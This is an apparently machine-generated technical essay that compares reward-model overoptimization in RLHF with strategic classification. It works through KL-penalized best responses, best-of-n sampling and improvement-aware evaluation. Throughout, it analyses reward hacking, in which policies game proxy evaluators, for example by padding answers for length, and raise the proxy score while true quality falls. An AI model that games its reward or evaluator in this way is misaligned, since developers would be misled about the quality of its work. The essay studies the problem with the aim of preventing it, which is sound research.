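# Reward-Model Overoptimization as Strategic Classification

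## Reward models, overoptimization and the strategic classification game

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model. People cannot grade every answer the model gives during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgments, and then adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. The predicted score keeps rising as the adjustment continues, but the quality of the answers often rises for a while and then falls.

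Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory that deals with a similar problem among people. A bank or a school sorts applicants by a rule. The applicants learn the rule and change whatever it measures, if the change is easy enough. The goal is to predict how they will respond and to choose a rule that still works after they do.

Writers on reward-model overoptimization and strategic classification both start from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They also both describe an evaluator, something that reacts to it, and a penalty for reacting. Whether results from one subject apply to the other depends on the details of each.

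### From preference pairs to an optimized policy

The standard way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. RLHF usually starts from a language model already trained on written examples of good answers. This model is a policy, meaning that it gives a probability to every possible response y for each prompt x. The starting version is called the reference policy, and it is the baseline for measuring all later changes to the policy.

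First, the reference policy generates two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) represents each comparison in the resulting dataset as a prompt, two responses and a preference label.

Developers then train a reward model on these records. It is typically a language model with an added output that returns one number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into scores, ties the numbers to people's choices:

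P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

Only differences between scores matter here, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction. For that reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each reward model's scores so that the reference policy averages zero. Giving each response a single score also forces all preferences into one ranking, and people's preferences don't always form one. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences depend on context and framing, and that on complex questions they can be intransitive. For example, someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

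Next, with the reward model frozen, developers adjust the policy to maximize

expected proxy reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The proxy reward is the reward model's score. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average natural logarithm of the ratio between each response's new and old probabilities, taken over responses drawn from the new policy. A response that has become ten times as probable counts as ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, in that average. The KL weight λ is the penalty subtracted from the proxy reward for each nat of divergence. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization maximizes the result by sampling responses, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more probable.

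*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a two-response example. On a political prompt, the reference policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The left-leaning answer earns a reward of 1, the neutral one earns 2, and λ is 1. Keeping the reference policy gives an average reward of 1.1 with no penalty. Always answering neutrally gives a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 2.3, for a net of −0.3. The best policy stays close to the reference policy, answering neutrally 23% of the time, for a net of about 1.16.

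A developer can also optimize against a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The resulting divergence depends only on n, and Gao and colleagues compute it as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the better of two responses moves the distribution by 0.19 nats, the best of sixteen by 1.8, and the best of a thousand by 5.9. The largest n they tried was 60,000, which gives only about 10 nats.

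### When the score and the quality part ways

Detecting overoptimization requires a standard of quality other than the reward model under test. Collecting enough human judgments is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. As the policies moved away from the reference, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

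Overoptimization is the range past the gold reward's peak, where further gains in proxy reward lower the gold reward. The two scores can diverge without it. Gao and colleagues analyze a case where the proxy is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. Optimization then raises the gold reward less than the proxy reward, but never lowers it.

Answer length is one example. Suppose the training pairs contain answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer answer is usually better because it explains more. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, but the data doesn't show where length stops helping. Early in optimization, the answers explain more, which helps readers. Later, the policy writes 800 words for a question that needed one line, and its score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues report that they had seen optimized policies do this in other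 experiments in the same setting.

The gold reward model is only a stand-in for human preferences. A human labeler may choose a response that merely looks right, and a reward model trained on human labels would learn from that mistake. Gao and colleagues note that their design does not measure this second source of overoptimization, so their curves describe the gap between two models more directly than the gap between a model and what people want.

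### Jury and Contestant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. Studies have found that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. An admissions office could use that number until parents found out and started buying books, which are cheap and do nothing for the child if unread. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, and under their definition it need not be dishonest or break any rule.

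They turn the story into a game. One player, Jury, has to sort a population. The other, Contestant, acts for the people in it. Each person has features x and a true label h(x), which is either +1 or −1. A cost function c(x, y) gives the price of changing features x into features y. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. Contestant, knowing f, then moves each person from x to the point

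Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

This move is the best response. Contestant's payoff is the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)) over the population. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) equals h(x), which is the probability that its verdict on the features people present matches the label they had before they changed anything.

With labels of −1 and +1, the best response reduces to a simple rule. Assume that staying put costs nothing.

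- A person whom f already accepts has a payoff of 1, which no move can beat, and stays.
- A rejected person who stays has a payoff of −1. Moving to some other rejected point gives −1 minus the cost, which is no improvement.
- Moving to an accepted point gives 1 − c(x, y). That beats −1 exactly when c(x, y) is less than 2.

A rejected person moves to the lowest-cost accepted point if the cost is less than 2, and otherwise stays. At a cost of exactly 2, moving and staying are equally good, and Hardt and colleagues assume that the person stays. The limit is 2 because that is the distance between the two labels; with labels of 0 and 1, it would be 1.

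Suppose each book costs 0.04 on the payoff scale, and the children who will do well are exactly those whose homes had at least 100 books before anyone reacted. Jury publishes the obvious rule, which is to accept any home with at least 100 books. A home with 50 books would have to buy 50 more at a cost of 2, so it doesn't. A home with 51 buys 49 more for 1.96 and is accepted. Every home with 52 to 99 books also buys enough to reach 100, so Jury wrongly accepts every home that started with 51 to 99.

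If Jury instead publishes a cutoff of 149, a home with 99 books stays out because reaching the cutoff would cost 2, while a home with 100 books pays 1.96 and gets in. Jury then classifies every home correctly, but families with 100 to 148 books have to buy more to get a place they already deserved.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower sees the commitment and responds. The leader has the advantage of choosing with the response in mind, as Jury does when it publishes 149. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, Jury can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. The two sides' interests can also align, since both do well when a strong student gets into a good school. For this reason, Hardt and colleagues set aside earlier models of spam and intrusion, which treated one side's gain as the other's loss.

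They also describe a version in which Jury doesn't know the true labels and has to request labeled examples, which come from the population before anyone saw f. RLHF has the same gap, where the preference pairs come from the reference policy but the reward model has to score responses from a policy that has since changed. Wolf and colleagues describe this gap when they explain why a single round of RLHF goes wrong.

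*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata's 2025 survey, describes later variants of the game. The agent's payoff is value minus cost. In some models the value depends only on passing or failing, as in the original game, while in others it is the score itself. The second kind fits RLHF more naturally because a reward model returns a score with no pass mark. The limit of 2 then no longer applies, and the agent keeps moving as long as the added value exceeds the added cost.

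### The correspondences, and the doubtful ones

In the strategic classification game, Contestant maximizes an evaluator's output minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The RLHF objective has the same form, which is the main reason the comparison is appealing. The table matches the remaining parts of the two problems.

| Strategic classification | RLHF | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
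| Jury | The developers who train the reward model and set λ | Yes, for a single round of training |
| Classifier f | The reward model | Yes, with a graded score in place of accept or reject |
| Contestant | The policy, together with the algorithm that optimizes it | Doubtful: the policy may have no aims of its own |
| Original features x | Responses from the reference policy | Yes, as a distribution over responses |
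| Changed features y | Responses from the optimized policy | Yes, as a distribution over responses |
| Cost c(x, y) | λ times the KL divergence | Doubtful: developers choose the price, and often set it near zero |
| True label h(x) | The gold reward | Doubtful: the gold reward applies to the new response, the label to the old features |
| Publication of f | The optimizer's access to proxy scores | Doubtful: the policy sees no rule, and developers may later replace the reward model |

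The difference in the label row is probably the most serious. Parents do not change a child's prospects by buying books, so it makes sense to hold Jury to the original label, which makes every move in the game gaming by definition. But if optimization makes a response more accurate, the response is better, and the gold reward model scores it as it now stands. Podimata treats work that allows for such improvement as a separate perspective on the field. In that work, some features are causal, so changing them changes the true label (a student studies more), and others are only proxies (a student switches schools for a better class rank). A version of the theory without that distinction would count every gain from RLHF as a loss that has not shown up yet.

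The cost row has a different problem. Parents have to pay for books whatever the school would prefer, whereas developers wrote the KL penalty into the objective and can set it wherever they like. Wolf and colleagues set it at 0.0001 per nat, so a move of 200 nats lowers the reward by 0.02 points. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty itself. A theory that relies mainly on cost to limit movement is a poor fit for an agent that can move at no cost, unless something other than λ limits the movement. The KL divergence also compares whole distributions, so nothing in RLHF corresponds directly to the cost of changing one particular response into another.

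Contestant represents people who want to be accepted, whereas a policy is a set of probabilities that an optimizer adjusts. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately but still observed overoptimization, so the comparison can't depend on the policy having a strategy in the everyday sense. Economists usually take a weaker reading, which requires only that behavior look as if something were maximizing a payoff. Wang and Huang (2026) explicitly adopt this reading for AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. It may be all that the mathematics of best response requires, but it gives no reason to expect a policy to plan ahead, bargain or hide what it is doing.

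It is doubtful that a reward model counts as published, as the game assumes, because the optimizer receives only the scores of the responses it samples. Best-of-n needs nothing else. Podimata remarks that people also seldom know the full rule they face, although most of the theory assumes that they do. In practice, millions of queries to a reward model may reveal more about it than any applicant knows about a bank's credit formula. It is harder to say whether the evaluator stays fixed after the policy has responded, since a developer can always train a new reward model.

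### Who has drawn the comparison

Few papers make this comparison explicitly. The clearest statement is in a short appendix by Wolf and colleagues, whose paper studies iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect preferences, fit a reward model and optimize the policy. They write that iterated RLHF simulates performative prediction, "or more specifically a version of strategic classification". Performative prediction is the broader theory of predictive models that change the data they are later applied to. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes strategic classification as the case of performative prediction in which the data shift because individuals respond rationally to a classifier.

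Wolf and colleagues use the wider theory of performative prediction to ask whether repeated retraining settles down. They mention the connection in the appendix, but they don't work out the mapping or specify a cost function or a payoff for the policy. They cite the founding paper on performative prediction but not Hardt and colleagues' paper on strategic classification.

A November 2026 monograph, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), gives a fuller account of the roles. It matches the terms of game theory with those of reinforcement learning and includes RLHF as a worked example. The designer who picks the reward model and the penalty is the leader. The policy optimizer is the follower, and its best response is the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. On this view, reward hacking, the broader name for raising a score without doing what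 the designer intended, is the follower's correct response to a commitment that the leader specified badly. The example borrows from contracts and mechanism design (choosing rules so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome) and has no classifier or true label.

Garrido-Merchán also distinguishes three kinds of correspondence between models. In an identity, the two models describe the same object under different names. In an exact reduction, a theorem maps solutions of one model to solutions of the other. An analogy fails under conditions that can be stated. Calling the policy optimizer a follower is close to an identity, because the follower's best response is the training objective. The further comparison to strategic classification looks like an analogy for now, given the four doubtful rows.

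Wang and colleagues use the same order of moves and ask what the leader should publish. In their political example, replacing the true values of 1 and 2 with rewards of 0 and 3 raises the share of neutral answers from 23% to 69%. More generally, they prove that when scores must lie between zero and a fixed maximum, the best reward model gives zero to every response below a prompt-dependent quality cutoff and the maximum to every response above it. Such a model is effectively an accept-or-reject classifier. But their leader takes the user's true utility as given and distorts it to overcome the reference policy's tendencies, whereas Jury distorts its rule to avoid accepting contestants who game it.

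Related work uses other frameworks. Wang and Huang model the developer and the AI agent as an employer and a worker whose job has many parts, only some of which the employer can measure. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the parts and puts too little into the unmeasured ones. Padding answers for an evaluator that favors longer ones is an example. Their model has no reference policy and no penalty for moving away from one, so it can't represent the tradeoff that λ controls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also describe policies as gaming their evaluators, but they attribute this to the information a reward model loses when it compresses many human aims into one score.

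Papers differ even on which player moves first. In reviewing earlier work, Wang and colleagues list a 2023 paper by Chakraborty and others that also makes the reward model the leader, and three papers from 2024 to 2026 that make the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. Both orders occur in practice. The reward model moves first when a developer freezes it and optimizes against it, and arguably moves second when the developer keeps refitting it to the policy's current outputs.

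## The policy as an agent that pays to change its answers

Once a developer freezes the reward model and chooses λ, an exact formula gives the policy that best trades proxy reward against divergence. Training only approximates this policy, but the formula lets us compare the policy term by term with a person who pays to change their features.

### The best response in closed form

Take a single prompt. Let r̂(y) be the proxy reward for response y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference policy gives it. The training objective, expected proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence, has exactly one maximizer:

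π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/λ) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward, which statisticians call an exponential tilt. One extra point of proxy reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when λ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when λ is 0.1.

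Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the formula without calculus. The proof needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r̂(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, so for any policy π

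objective = λ ln Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. Every other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly λ times its divergence from the tilt, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out.

In the two-answer political example from the previous section, Z is about 3.19, so the neutral answer has a probability of 23% and the best achievable net reward, ln Z, is 1.16, as before.

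The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman notes that two control theorists, Kappen and Todorov, reached it independently in 2005 and 2007. Researchers who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered it.

### Unusual answers cost more

The KL divergence is the average of ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y), and separating the two logarithms turns the objective into

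expected proxy reward − λ × expected surprisal + λ × entropy

The surprisal of a response is −ln π_ref(y), which is large when the reference policy rarely gives that response. A one-in-a-thousand response has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, and a one-in-a-million response has 13.8. Entropy is the average of −ln π(y) and measures how widely the policy spreads its probability.

Without the entropy term, the policy would always give the response with the highest proxy reward after subtracting λ times its surprisal. This is an ordinary best response, with a larger penalty for more unusual answers. The entropy term rewards variety, so the policy favors high-scoring responses without always giving the same one.

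Economists call this pattern logit choice. Garrido-Merchán shows that it is identical to the softmax policy of reinforcement learning when all options start equally likely. In one of the monograph's examples, two options are worth 0.4 and −0.4. A logit chooser picks the better one 69% of the time when λ is 1, and 98% of the time when λ is 0.2. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) covers unequal starting probabilities by adding the logarithm of each option's baseline probability to its payoff. The exponential tilt has the same form, except that the baseline in RLHF is a fixed reference policy rather than the person's own average behavior.

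At the optimum, every response has the same value after subtracting its share of the penalty from its reward. In the political example, the neutral answer has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.84, because the policy gives it more often than the reference policy did. The left-leaning answer has a reward of 1 and a penalty of −0.16, because the policy gives it less often. Both come to 1.16, so giving either one more often would not increase the policy's total reward minus penalty.

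The policy need not be an agent in any deeper sense. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) notes that for any policy, one can construct an objective that it maximizes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reads the same formula without an agent, treating the reference policy as a prior belief, exp(r̂(y)/λ) as evidence, and π* as the updated belief. It argues that the penalty explains the method's success better than reward maximization does, because reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while related methods that only minimize a divergence work well. Both readings give the same π*, so the calculations below hold under either.

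### A one-feature example

Suppose a response has a single feature φ, such as how much it explains, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Under the reference policy, φ follows a standard normal distribution, N(0,1). The true reward is φ − 0.125φ², so more explanation raises the reward up to φ = 4 and lowers it after that.

A developer fits a straight line to the true rewards of reference responses. The squared term is symmetric around zero, so it does not tilt the line, which has slope 1. By ordinary standards, the line is an excellent evaluator. It accounts for 97% of the variance in true reward, and only about one reference response in 32,000 lies beyond the turning point at 4.

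Multiplying the N(0,1) density by exp(φ/λ) gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a new mean, m = slope/λ. The KL divergence is m²/2. Compared with the reference policy, the average proxy reward rises by m and the average true reward by m − 0.125m².

| λ | Mean of φ | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
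| 0.125 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | −2.5 |

The true gain peaks at λ = 0.25. It is back to zero at λ = 0.125, and at λ = 0.1 the policy is worse than the reference policy, although the proxy gain keeps rising as λ falls. Each policy in the table is an exact best response, so the loss comes entirely from the evaluator's error far from its training data. The normal distribution is a convenient choice, and heavier-tailed errors can behave quite differently. The table also doesn't show how well curves of this kind fit measured ones.

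The spread of φ doesn't change, so the entropy doesn't either, and all of the divergence comes from added surprisal. A noiseless agent penalized λφ²/2 for a response with feature φ would always choose φ = 1/λ, and the policy's responses scatter around that value.

### Compared with an applicant's costs

The example also has an exact counterpart in strategic classification. Each reference response corresponds to a person who starts at φ and can move to φ′ at a cost of (λ/2)(φ′ − φ)². If people want a higher score on the fitted line, everyone moves up by 1/λ. The population ends at N(1/λ, 1), like the policy, and the average cost is 1/(2λ), which equals λ times the policy's KL divergence. We therefore can't distinguish the two by measuring the final responses or the average cost.

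This agreement depends on the normal distribution and the straight line. In general, an applicant's cost depends on how far the applicant moves, while the KL penalty depends on how rare the new answers are under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, a policy that always gives one of them incurs a penalty of 0.69λ, whether the two differ by a comma or contradict each other. A policy that gives answers the reference policy never gives has an infinite divergence, however similar those answers are to common ones. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) illustrates this problem for decision-making in general and proposes costs based on distance instead.

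The penalty for an answer also depends on how often the policy gives it. Korbak and colleagues rewrite the objective as an adjusted reward for each response, r̂(y) + λ(ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y)). If the reference policy gives an answer once in a million times, a policy that always gives it incurs a penalty of 13.8λ each time, while a policy that gives it 1% of the time incurs 9.2λ. By contrast, the price a family pays for a book does not depend on how many other families buy one.

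The surprisal part of the penalty resembles the separable costs that Hardt and colleagues concentrate on. In these, every state has its own cost, and a person who moves incurs the difference, or nothing if the new state's cost is lower. The cost of acquiring books has this form. Surprisal also assigns a cost to each end state, regardless of the route to it.

Their main theorem does not carry over to language models, though. For separable costs, they prove that Jury loses nothing by accepting everyone whose features have a cost above some cutoff. That makes sense for books, because the number a family can afford to reach is evidence of how many it started with. For a language model, the same rule would accept any response that the reference policy rarely gives, including gibberish. A sampled response has no starting point, so the evaluator is not trying to infer a label from one.

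The other major difference is who sets the cost. The standard theory assumes a fixed and known cost, as Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) observe in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*. They extend it to a designer who can change the cost at some expense. Their example is a bank that uses an applicant's number of credit cards as a feature and also issues credit cards, so it has some control over how hard they are to get. RLHF is an extreme case, because the developer controls the whole cost. In the numerical example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.25 turns a loss of 2.5 into a gain of 2 with the same evaluator, but a developer who sees only the proxy column would think 0.1 was the best setting.

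### When λ is zero

With no penalty, the policy's best response stops being informative. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among those tied for the highest score. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. In the one-feature example, no response has the highest score, so the mean of φ increases without limit.

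Very small penalties have nearly the same effect. With the penalty of 0.0001 per nat that Wolf and colleagues used, the example's best response would have a mean of 10,000 standard deviations. The example's scale is arbitrary, but a mean this large suggests that something other than λ determines where a policy ends up when the penalty is so small.

The decision to stop training may act as a penalty. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The same is true in the example if each step moves the mean m by a fixed amount, since the divergence is m²/2. A developer who stops at m = 4 gets the same policy that λ = 0.25 would have produced. A limit on divergence therefore implies a value of λ, equal to the slope divided by the mean at which training stops.

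When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes from the result that, in practice, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen divergence.

Still, a stopping rule is weaker than a cost. A cost affects which changes are worth making, because it favors those that raise the score with the least added divergence, whereas a stopping rule only limits how far the policy goes in whatever direction the optimizer takes it. Gao and colleagues did see a difference of this kind. Policies trained with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, but their gold reward did not measurably improve.

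Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm they used, also has an implicit penalty, but it measures divergence from a recent version of the policy. This slows the policy's movement without limiting the total distance. In the example, going from 0 to 4 in one move gives a divergence of 8 nats, while 100 steps of 0.04 add up to 0.08 nats if each is measured from the one before. Gao and colleagues report that the implicit penalty seemed to produce less overoptimization than the explicit one, and that they don't know why.

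### Best-of-n as a bounded search

Best-of-n sampling has no λ, but it needs computation to draw the responses, and the developer cannot remove that requirement. Ortega and colleagues describe a similar agent. It has too many options to examine them all, so it draws candidates at random from a prior and accepts one that passes a test favoring high utility. In their simulation with a million options, extra search brought smaller and smaller improvements. Best-of-n instead fixes the number of draws in advance and keeps the best one.

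The divergence formula given earlier follows from ranking responses by score. Let u be the fraction of reference responses that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The average logarithm of that ratio is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u for the best draw is −1/n. Hence

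KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Once n is large, each further nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the developer makes, while the formula grows without limit. The paper also proves that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. The formula should therefore be nearly exact for long answers, which almost never repeat, but it can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

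The figure also depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n when the average is taken over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's. At n = 1,000, the bound is about 992 nats. It is so large because most reference responses are almost never selected from a thousand samples, and this version of the divergence gives heavy weight to responses that the new policy makes much rarer.

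In the one-feature example, the best of 1,000 draws has an average φ of about 3.2, and the best of 60,000 only about 4.3. Reaching an average of 10, where the table shows so much damage, would take roughly 10²³ draws. A trained policy has no such limit, because each training step starts from a policy that earlier steps have already altered.

Dymetman proves that the exponential tilt reaches any given average reward with the least possible KL divergence, which is slightly less than best-of-n needs. In the example, matching the average reward of best-of-1,000 takes 5.3 nats with the tilt and 5.9 with sampling. Yet Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization. Their trained policies were therefore far from any tilt, which is unsurprising because the penalty was zero and nothing in the objective limited divergence.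 The closed-form best response thus describes such policies poorly, even if it is the exact solution to the objective with a penalty.

Researchers can get closer to the tilt without training by reweighting samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes 8,192 reference responses to each prompt and weights each by the exponential of its scaled proxy reward. The paper finds that gold reward grows with the amount of comparison data in the same way under this method as under best-of-n. The method can't reach large divergences, because even putting all the weight on one response yields only 9 nats.

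### A pass mark and a score

An applicant who has reached a cutoff has no reason to go further, but a scalar reward gives a policy no such stopping point.

This difference causes a technical problem in strategic classification. An accept-or-reject rule jumps from one value to another, so gradient methods can't optimize through it. A common workaround is to have simulated applicants try to raise the underlying score instead. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, show that with a linear score and a squared-distance cost, this makes every applicant move by the same amount. Some go far past the cutoff, while others stop short of it even though acceptance would justify the cost of reaching it. The workaround therefore misrepresents loan applicants, but it accurately describes a policy trained on a scalar reward.

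Their own method searches directly for the lowest-cost point that the classifier accepts, provided the cost is below 2. On a dataset of loan applicants with a neural-network classifier, it found ways for 21% of applicants to change the verdict, compared with 5% for the score-following method. Across nine datasets, it found more such changes in 17 of 18 comparisons. Levanon and Rosenfeld earlier replaced the jump with a smooth curve, which lets a developer train a classifier while accounting for how people will respond to it. Their method also works with neural networks if the score is linear in the representation where the costs apply.

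A language-model developer can also impose a pass mark by training the policy on a pass/fail verdict instead of a score. Suppose the evaluator in the example gives +1 to responses with φ of at least 2 and −1 to the rest. Only 2.3% of reference responses pass. The tilt raises that share to 15% when λ is 1 and to 99% when λ is 0.25. As λ approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, but the mean of φ never exceeds 2.37 and the divergence never exceeds 3.8 nats. The true gain settles at about 1.8, whereas the scalar evaluator produced a loss of 2.5 at λ = 0.1.

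The tilt multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so accepted responses keep their relative frequencies. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar target for a dialogue system that must never swear, in which responses without curse words keep their original proportions. Applicants who moved would instead all gather exactly at the cutoff, because that is the smallest move that lets them pass.

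This protection depends on a small positive λ and a well-chosen cutoff. When λ is exactly zero, the objective rates every distribution over accepted responses equally, so it neither pushes the policy toward extreme answers nor keeps it away from them. If the cutoff were φ = 8, the true gain would fall to about zero as λ became small, and a developer with only reference data has almost no examples showing that 8 is too high.

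## Telling gaming from real improvement

In the one-feature example, moving the average φ from 0 to 4 raised the true reward by 2, because the true reward is measured on the answers after optimization. The game of Hardt and colleagues cannot represent such a gain, because a person's label never changes. Even if families bought books and the children read them, Jury would still count every newly accepted child as a mistake.

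*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes the fixed label as one of the theory's key assumptions and relaxes it. Several other papers do the same, and their results depend heavily on what the evaluator already knows.

### The label before and the label after

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, compare two ways of scoring a classifier f. Let x be a person's original features, x′ the features after the best response to f, and y(·) the label that goes with a set of features. Then

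strategic error = probability that f(x′) differs from y(x)

improvement-aware error = probability that f(x′) differs from y(x′)

In the second formula, a person who acquires new features has the same chance of success as people who had those features all along. With a single feature, the best cutoff by this measure is at least as high as the ordinary cutoff, which ignores people's responses, and no higher than the gaming-proof one. The ordinary cutoff can be too low even when people really improve, because it is set where success and failure are equally likely. Everyone who changes their feature stops exactly at the cutoff, so accepting them is right only half the time.

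Accuracy may still be the wrong goal. In the book example, suppose that children read the books and that any child in a home with 100 books does well. A cutoff of 100 now makes no errors, because the homes that started with 51 to 99 books deserve their places once they reach 100. The cutoff of 149 makes no errors either, but it leaves those homes as they were, while the cutoff of 100 leads them to add enough books for their children to do well.

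In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) distinguish prediction risk, which is the average squared error of the scores after people respond to the scoring rule, from agent outcomes, which are the average true result after they respond. They show that one rule can't always serve both objectives. A teacher, for example, may care more about getting students to learn than about ranking them accurately. An RLHF developer is in the teacher's position, because accurate scores matter to the developer only as a means to good answers.

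Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, solve a version of the teacher's problem. True quality is a weighted sum of features, some of them hidden from the evaluator. If the score must also be a weighted sum, the best score keeps the true weights on the visible features, up to a common scale, and ignores the hidden ones. The evaluator can choose it without knowing people's starting features. With a pass mark, the same weights can do badly, because only people near the mark have a reason to change their features. In both cases, though, the evaluator already knows how each feature affects quality, which a reward model has to learn.

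### Effort that raises several scores at once

An evaluator who sees only features can't tell how a person produced them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when the evaluator can still encourage the right kind of effort. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more features.

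In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Studying improves both, cheating improves only the test, and copying answers improves only the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark. But if the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If every hour adds the same number of points, studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

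Suppose studying adds only 1 point to each mark. Twenty minutes of cheating and twenty of copying give the same marks as an hour of studying, with twenty minutes left over. So no grading rule that rewards higher marks can make the student study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this pattern is general. If a mix of other actions raises every feature at least as much with less effort, no such rule can induce the desired action. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features can. The size of the effort budget affects which weights work, but not whether any do. Choosing the best mix of actions to encourage is NP-hard in general.

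Padding can lengthen an answer without improving it, much as a student can complete homework by copying without learning the material. Padding may be the easiest way to write a long answer, but explanation also adds length and can make the answer more accurate or easier to follow. A reward model that gives enough weight to accuracy and clarity can favor explanation even if it also rewards length. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't show that training on preference pairs will find such weights, because they assume that the evaluator knows how every action affects every feature. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to agents who may not fully know the classifier or the causal relations between features, which is closer to the position of an optimizer that receives only scores.

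### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement as the average label after people respond to an evaluator minus the average label before. The evaluator incentivizes improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise.

In the one-feature example, improvement is the true gain, so the same fitted line incentivizes improvement at λ = 0.25, where the gain is 2, and gaming at λ = 0.1, where it is −2.5. But this definition can miss overoptimization. At λ = 0.2 the true gain is 1.875, which still counts as improvement even though the gain is already past its peak. A developer therefore also needs to know whether further optimization would increase the true gain.

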